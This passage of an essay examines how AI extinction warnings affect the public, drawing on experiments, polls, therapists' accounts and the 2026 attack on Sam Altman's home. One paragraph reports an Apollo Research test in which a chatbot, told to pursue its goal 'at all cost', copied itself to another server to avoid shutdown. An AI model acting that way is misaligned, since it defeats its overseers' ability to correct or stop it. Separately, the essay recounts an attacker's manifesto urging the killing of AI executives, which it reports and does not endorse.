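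The first argument is weaker than it was in 2023. That year the "Stochastic Parrots" authors put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) noted that by March 2026, AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and were making new contributions to theoretical physics. Such systems might still be nowhere near able to kill everyone, but it is no longer plausible that the warnings rest on imaginary abilities alone.

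Some evidence counts against the claim that the warnings are advertising. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned about extinction, but the heads of most of the larger technology companies, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, have just as much to sell and have dismissed or played down the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI also began to play it down as his company grew, although he would have had reason to keep warning if the warnings were good advertising. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Yudkowsky wants development of the technology stopped. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026. Ball thinks many people who issue warnings are sincere, though he adds that a sincere warning can still make the product sound impressive.

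Researchers have directly tested only one of the claims, that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If extinction warnings are a distraction, the people who read them should have cared less about present harms.

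The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reported that catastrophic headlines about AI increased participants' fear of catastrophe, but they remained just as concerned about biased decisions and lost jobs. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. Gilardi concluded that public debate doesn't have to choose between the two.

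This is good evidence that a person can hold both concerns at once. Lennard and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, however, are mostly concerned with legislatures and newsrooms, which have fixed time and space, and the evidence is weaker there. The experiments also measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines. They did not measure lasting anxiety, hopelessness or later behavior, so the extra fear they found may have faded within hours.

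Experiments on distraction also can't settle how much attention extinction risk deserves, so people who disagree about the size of the risk will go on disagreeing about this too. If the chance of extinction is negligible, time spent on it is wasted even if it doesn't displace other concerns, but if the chance is 10%, attention to present harms might distract from it.

### The case for candour

Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the AI industry first heard about the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a human across most tasks), they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He wrote in TIME that this was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to people in the field, and that anyone who reacted so sensibly deserved to know how bad the situation was.

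The evidence for this was second-hand. As a small test, one reader showed the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought it wise to slow down a great deal, given what experts believed. Another supported safeguards but found the article overwrought. Neither reaction looks like panic, though people reading an article as a favour to a friend are probably more patient with it than most readers.

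In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. He didn't expect technical work on alignment to succeed in time. But officials had become willing to discuss extinction since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and he thought governments might now agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI planned to say publicly what it believed, partly so that others would feel able to do the same.

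Gretta Duleba, who had earlier written about coping with fear of AI, set out MIRI's communications plan that May. She argued that audiences are tired of political messaging and can tell when someone is trying to manipulate them, so MIRI would be blunt. One supporter who disliked the change predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research that might have helped.

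By 2026, some on the political left had come to favor blunt warnings. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and argued for aggressive regulation on the same day that Lennard called extinction talk a distraction.

Someone can believe that the public is owed candour without believing that candour works. If a company may be about to build something that kills you, you have a claim to be told, even if the news will upset you or you will probably ignore it. Studies of distress and mobilisation can't refute that claim, but they can inform how often to repeat the warning, how vividly to put it and what to suggest that people do.

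But anyone who appeals to candour has to be accurate. Hinton has told an audience that a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down, adding, "This has already happened." Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, and found that a person had told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. Hinton's version was more frightening than what happened, though the result still matters because people will give AI systems careless instructions.

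### Whether candour works

Trippenbach and colleagues think public talk of AI extinction risk mostly doesn't cause panic, anxiety or fatalism, although they take the risk seriously. They are campaign and policy specialists who want more public pressure for AI regulation. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. If they are right, most people will dismiss an extinction warning before it can drive them to despair. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

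In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

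This method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them would persuade thousands of people to sign a petition or nobody at all. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could greatly affect the theme's score. A single line about AI as a therapist lowered the score for mental health. Participants chose between sentences on a screen and didn't sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so even the most popular theme may not lead to political action. The researchers did not measure anxiety or hopelessness.

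The researchers cite the 1983 film *The Day After* as proof that a frightening story can mobilise the public, and attribute its success to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. But the studies Susan Fiske reviewed found no change in people's views on arms control. The researchers also wrote before September 2026, when extinction warnings did hold the public's attention.

They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks in general, but this can conflict with candour. A campaigner who worries about all of these risks can do it honestly, while one who cares mainly about extinction would be hiding the main reason for the campaign. That campaigner might also win a law that protects teenagers from chatbots but does nothing about superintelligence.

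Greg Kestin and Soares studied what happens when people hear the extinction argument at length. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

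The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only six percentage points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
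|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The expert row is based on two people. Everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who later co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group. The study shows that an hour of argument can change some interested people's minds, but it provides little evidence about how someone who happens to see a headline would react.

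A higher estimate in this survey also doesn't imply fatalism. The question told people to assume that AI companies carried on "largely unimpeded", so someone could answer 95% and still believe that governments could prevent the disaster. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, which would be unlikely if people had just concluded that nothing could be done. But Kestin and Soares did not ask people how frightened or hopeless they felt, or follow up to see what they did next.

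## 2026: what polls, therapists and public behaviour showed as alarm spread

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting a gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026) alleged that he had come to the city to kill Altman, and that at the headquarters he had struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Fortune (2026) reported that court documents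 also quote him on "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). She also said he had a history of autism and mental illness, Bloomberg reported in *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. By July the defence was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

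Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, held extinction warnings partly responsible for extreme acts. In Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), she said nobody should be surprised by such acts when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if the speaker never mentions violence.

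Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of two protest groups, Pause AI and Stop AI. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said he had posted 34 messages on its public server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, but one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI's founders had belonged to Pause AI until Holly Elmore, who leads its American organisation, expelled them for wanting to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. Moreno-Gama asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

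Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and, among a fringe, extreme behaviour.

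Weiss-Blatt could point to an earlier case from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place. Callers had warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed him that year, and he was still missing in April 2026.

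If the writings are Moreno-Gama's, they show that he was thinking about extinction, but not what he would have done if he had never heard of the idea. A person in acute psychosis may seize on whatever frightening story is in the news, and might have attacked someone else for another reason. Or the warnings may have given an ill man a cause and a target that he would not otherwise have had. Finding out which is true would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't, and such attacks are so rare that the comparison would need an enormous number of people. Weiss-Blatt could therefore be right about a handful of listeners, which would be enough to get somebody killed, even if nearly everyone else reacts calmly.

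The alleged attack looks closer to the danger Yudkowsky raised in "Death with Dignity", that people who believe everyone is about to die will talk themselves into desperate schemes. It doesn't look much like panic, because a journey from Texas with a list of addresses takes planning. It looks even less like fatalism, because "Your Last Warning" asked others to join a movement, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the outcome can still change.

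### The September warnings and the polls

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction and objected that slowing down would help China, The Express Tribune reported in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

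Pollsters had been asking about AI extinction risk since the first large wave of warnings, so there is a rough baseline. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. A person who thinks the risk is small can still agree that governments should take it as seriously as pandemics, so the 59% is not the share who expected extinction.

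The best guide to opinion shortly before the September alarm is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

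Those figures imply that about 7% of voters who expected extinction (two in 27) gave AI a high rank, almost the same share as among voters in general. "Don't care" is too strong, though, since a voter limited to two choices may still care a good deal about a third. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, expects opinion to move quickly if the danger starts to affect people's own lives.

Several organisations ran polls during or just after the September warnings. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for POLITICO. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers with those YouGov collected in 2023.

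| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% agreed |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said this was likely |
| POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
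| YouGov | September 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September 2026 (release) | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The June and September polls asked different questions of different groups. In June, 27% of the registered voters polled by The Argument thought extinction was likely. In September, 73% of the adults polled by Quinnipiac were at least somewhat concerned that it was possible. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could truthfully say no to the first question and yes to the second, so the two figures don't show that the warnings nearly tripled the number of frightened people.

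Headline poll figures depend heavily on the mildest answer they include. POLITICO's 63% falls to 37% without the people who chose "moderate", and Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% without those who were only somewhat concerned.

Poll results on importance vary just as much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Four months earlier, only 6% of voters polled by The Argument had put AI in their top two issues. Some of that gap may reflect the September news, but people can call any number of issues very important, while The Argument limited them to two.

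Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest a trend in the wrong direction. In May 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October Ortutay and Sanders reported a figure of 64%, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The drop more likely reflects differences between the two polls than Americans growing calmer during a month of extinction warnings.

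Comparisons are safer when one pollster repeats its own question. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, 11 points higher than in April 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the figure was 53%. Opinion had therefore grown more negative before the September warnings and barely changed afterwards. But the question concerns daily life, and a person could become much more worried about extinction without expecting AI to do more day-to-day harm.

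YouGov's comparison is about extinction itself, but its two polls are three years apart. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If warnings simply frightened everyone who heard them, concern should have risen in both groups. Conservatives may have taken their cue from Trump, or the two groups may have heard different news. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a political divide over AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. The gap was smaller in POLITICO's poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

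### Whether the public had given up

When Quinnipiac offered people four statements about what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar preference for slowing over stopping. In POLITICO's poll, which offered a simpler choice, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on.

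This is some evidence against widespread fatalism, because people who think the outcome is settled have little reason to care how fast the companies go. The 17% who told POLITICO that the risk was "almost certain" are the most likely to be fatalists, but they may have meant that disaster is almost certain unless somebody intervenes. Many more people than that supported a pause.

Still, telling a pollster that companies should slow down takes little effort, and people can want a remedy without expecting anyone to provide it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party would do better. A junior-high science teacher in Utah told them she was frustrated that the president would let the companies do whatever they wanted. Such frustration can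 lead to political action or to resignation, depending on whether people think they can influence the government.

The two Quinnipiac answers add up to 77%. In Fiske's review, the same share of people supported a nuclear freeze, but most of them did nothing to bring one about. To find out whether the public has become fatalistic about AI, pollsters would need to ask people whether extinction can still be prevented and whether anything they do could help.

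### From concern to distress

Landymore (2026) reported the POLITICO results under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but respondents had rated a risk rather than described how they felt. People can rate a risk highly without feeling afraid. Many Americans in the 1980s thought a nuclear war fairly likely but seldom worried about it. Quinnipiac's word, "concerned", is closer to a feeling but covers everything from mild disapproval to lying awake at night.

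Psychologists have questionnaires for AI anxiety, but these weren't designed to measure fear of extinction. The AI Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed in Taiwan, has 21 items, most of them about learning to use AI or losing work to it. Others cover misuse, loss of control and unease around humanlike robots. A clerk who dreads retraining could score high without ever having thought about extinction, so using a high score as evidence against extinction warnings requires checking which items produced it.

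Psychologists have also linked p(doom) views to loneliness and to neuroticism, a tendency to experience negative emotions often and strongly. These correlations don't show that extinction warnings make people miserable. People who already worry a lot may find predictions of disaster more convincing, and lonely people may spend more time online, where they are more likely to come across them. Fear of extinction could also make people lonely, as it did for the doctoral student whose lab didn't take his fear seriously. Researchers would learn more by measuring the same people's mood before and after they first heard the argument.

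Therapists' reports are closer to actual distress. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, told the New York Times on 1 October that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it affected even clients who didn't work in technology. Coleman (2026), who quoted her in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, also reported that therapists were seeing more people with such worries and predicted that the number would "rise exponentially".

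Thompson's account is good evidence that the distress exists outside opinion polls. But it doesn't show how large the increase was, because it includes no count of clients who raised the subject before September. Clients may also bring up AI because it is in the news, when a year earlier they would have described the same anxiety in terms of money or politics. And Silicon Valley is unusual, since even people there who don't work in technology are likely to have friends or relatives who do.

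The reports also don't separate fear of extinction from other fears about AI. "Existential" can refer to the survival of humanity or to a person's sense of purpose. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, used the phrase "techistential dread" for uncertainty about whether a new technology will create opportunities or threaten "human thriving". That could describe someone whose profession is disappearing. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. If he saw a therapist about this, he would count as a case of AI anxiety, but extinction warnings would have had little to do with it.

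The therapy company Thriveworks reported in September that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) covered the finding and included therapists' suggestions, such as keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts. Thriveworks has a commercial interest in people seeking help for anxiety, which is a reason to look closely at its survey questions.

### What people did

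An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll release from March, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it got worse. People panicking about AI would probably have avoided it. But many people need it for work or school, and the poll came six months before the September warnings.

The fall in AI shares during the September alarm is poor evidence that investors feared extinction. Investors who expected new regulation or lower profits would also have sold, and someone who believed that everyone was about to die would gain little by moving money into safer investments.

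Some people responded by protesting. Members of Stop AI joined a "Stop the AI Race" demonstration in San Francisco in March, and Pause AI's American organisation was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. Both groups were active well before September, so the useful comparison is turnout before and after Coxon's resignation. A lasting rise in turnout would count against the idea that warnings make people give up, but anxiety could rise too, as it did among disarmament activists in the 1980s.

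Calls to crisis lines would be better evidence about severe distress, if staff recorded what callers feared. Household saving would be harder to interpret. People who expect extinction may stop paying into their pensions, as some AI researchers did, but people who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more. These effects could cancel out in the national figures, so researchers would have to ask people which fear they had.
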